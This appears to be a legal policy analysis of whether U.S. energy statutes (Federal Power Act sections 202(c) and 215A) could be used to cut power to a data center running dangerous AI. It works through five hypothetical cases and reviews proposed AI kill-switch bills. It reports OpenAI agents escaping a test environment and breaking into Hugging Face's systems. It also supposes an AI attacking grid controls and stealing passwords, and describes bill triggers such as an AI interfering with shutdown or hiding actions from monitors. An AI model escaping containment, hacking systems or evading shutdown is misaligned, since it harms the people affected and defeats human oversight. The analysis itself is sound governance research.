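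Meanwhile DOE kept issuing new orders, and each one needed its own challenge. Attorney General Nessel requested rehearing and a stay of the fourth and fifth orders, in filings of roughly 90 pages each. Goldberg (2026), in *DOE's Wright Extends Mich. Coal Plant's Life Into 2nd Year*, reported that the fifth order came days after the judges heard argument about the first. According to Jones Day, the D.C. Circuit had put the petitions about other plants on hold until it decided the Campbell case.

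Consumers Energy reported spending more than $300 million by mid-November 2026. At $600,000 a day, the 476 days before the ruling would account for about $285 million of that. At the May hearing, the company's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million, Canary Media reported, presumably after subtracting what the plant earned by selling electricity. Michigan and the other challengers estimated much higher costs.

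The first order had expired more than a year before the court canceled it. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to cancel, but they make an exception when such orders expire before a court can review them and the same challenger is likely to face another. The Supreme Court recognized this exception in *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911), which concerned an expired order from the railroad regulator. Campbell easily fits this exception because DOE had renewed its order five times before the court ruled.

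### Challenging a 15-day order

A section 215A order lasts at most 15 days unless the Secretary reissues it, so it could expire before the Secretary has to answer a request for rehearing. Suppose a company requested rehearing on the day it received the order and DOE did not respond. The company could petition a court on day 30, two weeks after the order expired. If nobody expected another order, the court might dismiss the case as moot without deciding whether the first one was lawful.

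Section 313 may not apply to emergency orders under section 215A. DOE assumed in its 2018 rule that it does, but section 313 covers orders of "the Commission", and in section 215A Congress gave the emergency power to "the Secretary" while giving other tasks to the Commission. Under section 202(c), by contrast, the Secretary inherited the Commission's power. If section 313 doesn't apply, a challenger could probably sue in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. That might be better for the challenger, because a district judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours.

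### What a court would examine

A court would start with what the statute means. A&O Shearman's *What's next for FERC after Chevron* explains that *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had to accept any "permissible" agency reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court soon set aside a 2023 D.C. Circuit judgment that had used *Chevron* to uphold a FERC decision about a Montana solar project, and told the court to reconsider. Pillard (2025), who wrote the Campbell ruling a year later, recounted this history in the new opinion. A Secretary who says that "emergency" or "emergency measures" covers a new kind of danger would therefore have to persuade the judges that this is the best reading.

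Under section 313, the agency's factual findings are conclusive if "substantial evidence" supports them, even if the judges disagree with them. Substantial evidence means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. If DOE had a detailed engineering study predicting blackouts in a particular city, and a state's experts disagreed, DOE would probably win on that point.

The evidence also has to support the reasons DOE gave when it issued the order. This can become a problem when DOE renews an order many times. The Regulatory Review reports that NERC lowered the "elevated" risk rating behind the first Campbell order to "normal" for the summer of 2026, without counting Campbell and the other plants DOE had kept open. By then DOE was relying on conditions it expected to last for years.

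The Secretary has the most freedom in choosing what to order. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary order the measures that "in its judgment" will best meet the emergency, and *Loper Bright* recognized that Congress can leave some choices to an agency. A court would be slow to second-guess a decision to run one power plant instead of another. But this freedom covers only measures that the statute permits, so if section 202(c) doesn't allow cutoffs, the Secretary can't order one even after judging that it would work best.

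### Reasons that hide the real one

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) makes it risky for a Secretary to cite a power shortage when shutting down a site for some other reason. The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back.

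The Court limited this rule, accepting that officials often have unstated political motives and that courts should not normally investigate what an official was thinking. An order justified by a real shortage would probably survive even if the Secretary was also glad to see the site lose power. The government's legal risk is greatest when the shortage is doubtful and the order singles out one customer, especially if officials have said publicly that they want that customer shut down for another reason.

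If the government loses on this ground, it can still issue a new decision with an honest explanation, though in the census case the administration ran out of time and dropped the citizenship question. For an emergency order, the honest reason would also have to be one the statute allows.

### Whether a court can review the President's determination

No court has decided whether it can review a determination that a grid security emergency exists, because no President is known to have made one. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard, it held that courts can't review how a President uses discretion granted by a statute. The government could also cite *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Court held that the President alone decides whether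 there is an emergency that justifies calling out the militia.

A challenger could avoid part of this problem by suing over the Secretary's order. The Secretary has no power under section 215A without a grid security emergency, so a court would have good reason to check that the President's document describes one. A court would probably strike down the order if the document described a heat wave, which isn't on the statute's list. But it would probably defer to the President if the document described an imminent cyberattack, even if the challenger thought the intelligence was weak.

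Constitutional claims have a better chance. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Congress had barred courts from reviewing such orders, but the court still held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. In a real emergency, though, a court might let the government act first and hear the company afterwards.

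### Getting a ruling in hours or days

Until a court intervenes, an unlawful order has the same practical effect as a lawful one. A utility can disconnect a site in minutes, and a ruling a year later can't restore the time the owner lost. If an order is meant to last only a few days, whether the utility obeys may matter more than whether a court would eventually uphold it.

A challenger who can't wait has to ask for a stay. Challengers usually ask DOE first, as Nessel did, and then a court of appeals. The court can sometimes suspend an order before the ordinary deadlines have passed, to protect its ability to decide the case later. Judges consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and the public interest. Losing money usually isn't irreparable harm unless it threatens to destroy the business.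 A hospital about to lose power would have a much stronger claim than a company losing revenue, and credible evidence that the site endangered people would weigh heavily against any stay.

The other way to get a quick hearing is to refuse to obey the order. The government would then have to ask a district court for an injunction, and would have good reason to do so quickly. But the company would risk the daily penalty, and the judge might refuse to hear its argument that the order was unlawful, because Congress gave that question to the courts of appeals.

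Courts can rule quickly in high-stakes cases, but a section 215A order could still expire before they finish reviewing it. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies asked a judge to block the seizure that same night. A district court refused the next day but ruled for them three weeks later, and on June 2 the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The final ruling came 55 days after the seizure, which was very fast for a case of that size but more than three times as long as a section 215A order can last without renewal.

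## Whether either statute could cut power to dangerous AI hardware

No Secretary seems to have used either section to shut down a data center, and no court has ruled on whether the Secretary could. Much would depend on practical details, such as how the site gets its power, so an example is useful.

### An invented site

Suppose a company owns a data center that trains and runs advanced AI systems. At full load it draws 1,000 megawatts, and an investor-owned utility can supply all of it over a high-voltage transmission line. The company also owns 300 megawatts of gas turbines, fed by a pipeline, and 700 megawatts of diesel generators with two days of fuel, all of which normally sit idle.

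Some of these details favor the government. An investor-owned utility clearly has to obey a valid order under either section, and a direct connection to the transmission system avoids the dispute over local distribution lines.

The company's generators make it much harder for the government to cut power to the computers. If the utility opens its breakers, batteries keep the computers running until the generators start, and the generators then supply as much power as the utility did.

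| Step | Grid | Turbines | Diesels | Total available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 MW | Idle | Idle | 1,000 MW |
| The utility cuts its supply | 0 | 300 MW | 700 MW | 1,000 MW |
| The diesel runs out after two days | 0 | 300 MW | 0 | 300 MW |
| The company also stops the turbines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two days, the turbines could still supply 300 megawatts, enough for 150,000 AI chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. The company could also keep the diesels running if it had more fuel delivered.

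To shut the site down, the government would therefore need one command for the utility and another for whoever controls the generators. Perez points out that cutting power may corrupt the logs investigators need and doesn't undo what an AI system has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records.

### Case 1: The AI is dangerous, but the grid is sound

Suppose the AI is breaking into hospital computers or helping someone make a biological weapon, and the company can't or won't stop it. Suppose also that the region has electricity to spare and nothing threatens the grid.

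Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cyberattack didn't threaten anyone's electricity supply.

The Secretary's lawyers would probably rely on section 202(c), arguing that an AI system that may soon kill people is an emergency in the ordinary sense of the word and that the section's phrase "other causes" has no stated limit. Congress let the Secretary decide whether an emergency exists and choose the order that "in its judgment" will best meet it and serve the public interest, and preventing mass deaths surely serves that interest. The lawyers would add that the judges in the Campbell case were thinking about coal plants, not a danger like this one.

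This argument has some appeal, but each part of it runs into trouble under the Campbell ruling.

**"Other causes."** The D.C. Circuit requires that the harm come from a shortage of electricity, whatever the cause of the shortage. One test is whether more electricity would help. It would help a city in a heat wave, but not the hospitals the AI is attacking.

The Campbell order failed because DOE had shown only a "mere possibility" of a shortfall. The lawyers would have an even more speculative case if they argued that the AI threatens supply because a system that can break into a hospital might one day break into a utility. If the government had specific evidence of a planned attack on the grid, the facts would be those of case 2.

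An order must "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The "and" makes serving the public interest an additional requirement, so it can't replace an emergency that the section covers.

The words "in its judgment" apply to the Secretary's choice of measures. The Secretary also determines whether an emergency exists, but the Campbell court decided for itself what "emergency" means and rejected what it called DOE's "sweeping conception" of the power.

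The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). A public health law let officials order inspection, fumigation, disinfection and "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary" to stop diseases from spreading. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to halt evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court read "other measures" in light of the specific measures listed before it and let evictions resume, even though the disease had already killed more than 600,000 Americans. The Secretary's lawyers could reply that halting evictions affects a disease only indirectly, while cutting power acts directly on the dangerous machine. But an order under section 202(c) has to address a problem with the electricity supply.

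The Campbell test also requires a need for immediate action by DOE rather than the states. The government might well meet this requirement, since the danger could be hours away and state utility regulators have little experience with AI.

Even if a court accepted that there was an emergency, the government could order only what section 202(c) allows. Disconnecting a customer isn't among the actions it lists, and on a grid with spare power, disconnecting the site wouldn't help anyone else get electricity.

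Shutting down the generators would require a separate order. Lawyers could argue that the power to order "such generation" as will best meet the emergency includes ordering none at all. But nobody has tested that reading, and it is doubtful that DOE can give orders to a company that generates electricity only for itself. Section 202(c) covers only electricity, so the Secretary couldn't use it to stop gas or diesel deliveries.

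The government would therefore have to win several doubtful arguments, and if it lost on the generators alone, the computers would keep running.

Section 215A offers no better basis for cutting power to dangerous AI hardware. Making a biological weapon isn't among the causes it lists for a grid security emergency. An attack on hospital computers also falls outside the definition, as an attack on banks does, because the grid doesn't depend on either.

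An order to cut the site's power in this case would therefore almost certainly be unlawful under section 215A, and very likely unlawful under section 202(c) as long as the Campbell ruling stands. The site might still lose grid power until a court ruled.

### The same order in another court

The company could normally bring its challenge in the D.C. Circuit. If another appeals court heard the case, it could interpret "other causes" for itself. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, might be the government's best choice because its 1979 decision on wheat futures was deferential. However, that case involved no danger outside the futures market.

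The Supreme Court could overturn the Campbell ruling without helping the government in this case, because it could side with DOE on timing and the states' role and still require a shortage.

The Court has also been wary of agencies that claim sweeping powers under old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act let it shift the country's power generation away from coal. It said Congress must clearly authorize a power of such economic and political importance. The government could reply that an order against one data center is much smaller, but the justices would probably consider that its reading of section 202(c) would apply to every factory, laboratory and business that uses electricity.

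The government's chances would be somewhat better outside the D.C. Circuit, but an order would still probably be unlawful. Even a court that accepted the broad reading of "other causes" would have to find that the statute authorizes the government to disconnect the site and, separately, to keep its generators off.

### Case 2: The AI is attacking the grid, or is about to

Now suppose utilities find an intruder in the control systems of several major substations and trace it to the data center. The AI has already switched off some equipment, or it has stolen operators' passwords and is preparing to switch equipment off.

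Congress wrote section 215A for this kind of threat. Once the President had declared a grid security emergency, cutting power to the source of the attack would be an obvious measure for the Secretary to order.

The company might object that the attack was not a "malicious act", but that objection would have merit only if no person had intended the attack or knowingly let it continue.

The company could also argue that unplugging the site's internet connection would stop the attack without cutting the site's power. But under the statute, the test is what is necessary "in the judgment of the Secretary". A court would probably accept that an AI system skilled at hacking might find another way to connect, and that cutting the power is more reliable.

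An order that only told the utility to cut the supply would be harder to defend because it would do little to protect the grid. The AI could continue its attack using power from the site's own generators, so the Secretary would also have to order the company to keep its turbines and diesels off. Because the site connects directly to the transmission system, the company is probably a "user" that section 215A covers, provided the line it uses is critical electric infrastructure.

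#### How far an order could go

Section 215A doesn't limit the Secretary to actions involving electricity. If the company is a user, the Secretary could probably order it to stop the AI's programs or disconnect certain computers from the internet. Such an order would be easier to defend than one that cut power to the whole site, because other work there could continue.

The Secretary could also act against other data centers running the same AI system if there was evidence that they were about to join the attack. A high score on a test of hacking ability wouldn't be enough, because it measures what a system can do and doesn't show that an attack is imminent.

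The Secretary probably couldn't order the company to destroy its chips or give up unrelated research. Once the AI could no longer reach the grid's controls, those steps wouldn't make the grid more reliable.

An order also helps only if the government knows which building's power to cut. In the July incident, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. If an AI system has spread widely, finding all of its hardware could be "effectively impossible", according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

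#### When the justification ends

The order would come up for renewal after 15 days. Suppose that by day 5 the utilities have removed the intruder and changed every stolen password, and by day 12 inspectors have confirmed that the company has isolated the AI. There would be little reason to renew the order. DOE could check the company's progress, because the Code of Federal Regulations lets it require a detailed account of what the recipient of an order has done to comply.

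If the AI would resume its attack as soon as the power came back, the President could determine every 15 days that the order was still needed. But if the only remaining worry was that the AI might help someone make a biological weapon, the order would have to end, because that danger has nothing to do with the grid.

#### Section 202(c) as a fallback

If the attack was likely to cause serious outages, section 202(c) would probably apply too. The Secretary could then order power plants elsewhere to make up for lost supply. It is less certain that the Secretary could order the site disconnected, because disconnection isn't on the section's list. The argument for allowing it is stronger than in case 1, since cutting off the attacker would help keep power flowing to everyone else.

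An order under section 215A would probably be lawful in this case. Confidence is fairly high if a person is behind the attack and moderate if the AI acted on its own. It is uncertain whether an order under section 202(c) would be lawful.

### Case 3: The site's demand endangers the grid

When an AI company trains a model, thousands of chips start and pause together, so a site's power demand can change very quickly. Suppose demand at the hypothetical site keeps jumping between 400 and 1,000 megawatts, causing voltage problems that could make nearby power plants disconnect. The swings would pose this risk whether or not the AI itself is dangerous.

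Utilities and grid operators are already preparing for such problems. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026) describes the conditions they set for large customers that want to connect. Among the organizations compared, only Southern Company and California's grid operator have rules covering all three of the main tools:

- automatic disconnection when the grid's frequency falls too low
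- automatic disconnection when its voltage falls too low
- curtailment on instruction

The Long Island Power Authority, a public utility in New York, can tell large customers to reduce their load in an emergency. It also requires them to cut load automatically, within 0.3 seconds, if the frequency falls below 59.5 hertz (60 is normal). The cut must be at least 17 percent of the customer's maximum demand or half of its current demand, whichever is less. At full load, the hypothetical site would have to cut 170 megawatts, far faster than any official could issue an order.

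The Secretary would have a plausible case for acting under section 202(c), which names a sudden increase in demand as a cause of emergencies. If the swings could black out the surrounding area, they would create a risk of harm from inadequate supply. DOE has treated voltage problems as emergencies before, in a 2017 order for Oklahoma that kept a coal unit running to support voltage.

The Campbell ruling allows DOE to step in only when states, utilities and grid operators "are unable or unwilling to respond". The utility can open its own breakers, and its agreement with the company may already allow it to do so. DOE would have a better case if the agreement didn't cover the problem and the utility was afraid to act because the company had threatened to sue. Even then, DOE would still have to persuade a court that section 202(c) allows disconnection.

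Section 215A wouldn't apply to ordinary swings in demand. It might apply if someone made the computers start and stop in a pattern meant to damage the grid. The government would then have to show that the pattern disrupted the electronic devices or communications networks the grid depends on, not just the flow of power.

The utility or grid operator could probably cut the site off under its own rules. A DOE order would probably be lawful if they couldn't or wouldn't act, though confidence in that is low. Either way, the company could switch to its own generators and keep the AI running. That would be acceptable here because the aim is only to protect the grid. The company could reconnect once it showed that it had steadied its demand, for instance by adding batteries.

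### Case 4: A heat wave gives the Secretary a reason to choose the site

Suppose the grid operator expects to be 800 megawatts short from 4 to 9 p.m. on three hot days. The Secretary, who is worried about the AI, orders the utility to disconnect the site before any other customer.

The argument for the order is that the shortage is real and some customers will have to lose grid power. Disconnecting one data center could spare several hundred thousand homes. DOE's backup generation orders already single out similar sites, so the hypothetical data center would qualify for the same treatment even if its AI were harmless.

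The company would reply that the heat wave is a pretext, and its case would be stronger if the Secretary had left similar data centers on the grid. It could also point out that DOE never clearly granted PJM's request to let utilities disconnect data centers.

The Secretary's order for the generators would matter even more. If the site switches to its own generators, it stops drawing 1,000 megawatts from the grid, which more than covers the shortage, but the AI keeps running. To stop the AI, the Secretary would have to keep the generators off. That wouldn't free any more power for other customers, and it could make the shortage worse if the generators could supply the grid. A court could see that this part of the order had nothing to do with the heat wave, even without evidence of the Secretary's motives.

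The shortage would also justify cutting the site off for only 15 hours over the three days. The company could resume using grid power each night, and permanently once the heat wave ended.

An order to move the site onto its own generators would very likely be lawful under section 202(c), as long as the shortage was real. An order for the utility to disconnect the site would probably be lawful too, but confidence in that conclusion is low because no court has ruled on such an order. An order to keep the generators off would almost certainly be unlawful, although a court probably wouldn't rule until the heat wave was over. Section 215A doesn't apply, because heat isn't one of its listed causes.

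### Case 5: The United States is at war

During a war, the Secretary can use section 202(c) without finding a shortage or any other cause of an emergency. Whether this would allow an order against the site depends on the site's connection to the war.

**War industries need the site's electricity.** Suppose shipyards and weapons factories are short of power, and the Secretary orders the utility to send them the 1,000 megawatts the site normally uses. This is close to what the FPC did in the 1940s, and it would very likely be lawful. The shortage would justify the order even if a court decided that the war clause required a formal declaration of war.

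If an enemy government took control of the AI and used it against American forces while the grid was working normally, the Secretary's best argument would be that the war itself is the emergency. Judges might be reluctant to interfere.

Section 202(c) allows the same list of orders in wartime as in other emergencies. The Campbell court described it as a power to "briefly compel generation or interconnection" during wars and other emergencies, and cutting off a data center is neither generation nor interconnection. An order to do so would probably be unlawful even in wartime, but confidence is low because no court has interpreted the war clause.

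**The AI is dangerous for an unrelated reason.** The war clause doesn't help the government here, so an order would very likely be unlawful, as in case 1.

War alone doesn't trigger section 215A, but an enemy attack on the grid would, and the analysis would then be the same as in case 2. If the military depended on the data center, the Secretary could instead use section 215A to protect its power supply, by designating it as critical to defense and then issuing orders during a grid security emergency.

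### The five cases compared

The table gives the likely answer for each case, with the degree of confidence in parentheses.

| Case | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous AI, sound grid | Unlawful (high, but lower outside the D.C. Circuit) | Unlawful (very high) |
| 2. AI attacking the grid | Uncertain | Lawful (fairly high if a person is behind the attack, moderate if not) |
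| 3. Demand endangers the grid | Lawful if utilities and grid operators can't or won't act (low) | Unlawful unless someone causes the swings to attack the grid (high) |
| 4. Heat wave: move the site to its own generators | Lawful (high) | Unlawful (very high) |
| 4. Heat wave: have the utility disconnect the site | Lawful (low) | Unlawful (very high) |
| 4. Heat wave: keep its generators off | Unlawful (high) | Unlawful (very high) |
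| 5. War: send its power to war industries | Lawful (high) | Unlawful unless the grid is under attack (high) |
| 5. War: cut off computers the enemy is using | Unlawful (low) | Unlawful unless they threaten the grid (high) |
| 5. War: cut off an AI unrelated to the war | Unlawful (high) | Unlawful unless it threatens the grid (high) |

### What researchers and lawmakers have proposed

No published proposal for shutting down dangerous AI appears to rely on section 202(c) or section 215A. Researchers have written more about how to shut down AI hardware than about who can legally order a shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says it may be crucial for authorities to be able to shut down a data center quickly, and lists technical steps for doing so. Barnett discusses powering off AI chips as a last resort under an international agreement, with inspectors from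 rival countries checking that the chips stay off.

Perez lists six places where someone could stop an AI system, including the model, the servers it runs on and the power supply. He surveyed forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe and Asia, and found that none of those in force covers the power supply. He proposes a law that would let an agency order companies that provide computing infrastructure to stop specified AI activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would expire after a short time unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. His examples of companies that could receive orders include computing providers and services that host AI models, but not electric utilities.

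In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models, and some operators of computing clusters, to be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed it.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an explicit power to order a shutdown. The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

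- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- the system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off users or shut the system down entirely. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, more than twelve times the maximum daily penalty under the Federal Power Act.

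This power would fit case 1 much better than either electricity statute, because it doesn't depend on a threat to the grid. An order to stop running the model would also apply whether the site was using grid power or its own generators. But the bill relies on the company's cooperation and doesn't give the Secretary power over the site's electricity. It also requires an incident to have already happened, so it might not allow an order against an AI that was about to cause its first serious harm.

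The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test and used an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). So the bill might not have covered that attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

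#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an advanced model. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

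The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any harm occurred, and it would cover a model that a company was using only internally. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day. Like the Kill Switch Act, the bill directs its orders at AI developers, not utilities.

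#### Other bills and legal routes

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligent AI. Their summary of the bill doesn't mention cutting off electricity. Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would pause construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. It doesn't target the power supply of data centers that are already running.

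The two pending bills to amend section 202(c) would narrow it. S. 4337 would let DOE delay a power plant's retirement only when the grid operator asked and there was no other way to meet the emergency. H.R. 7977 would limit the section to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months. The Congressional Research Service's description of the two bills doesn't mention AI.

Under existing law, a government could also consider export controls, the President's wartime powers over communications, or the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center has analyzed that act's limits as applied to AI. As Kranz explains, declaring a national emergency can also unlock powers in other statutes.
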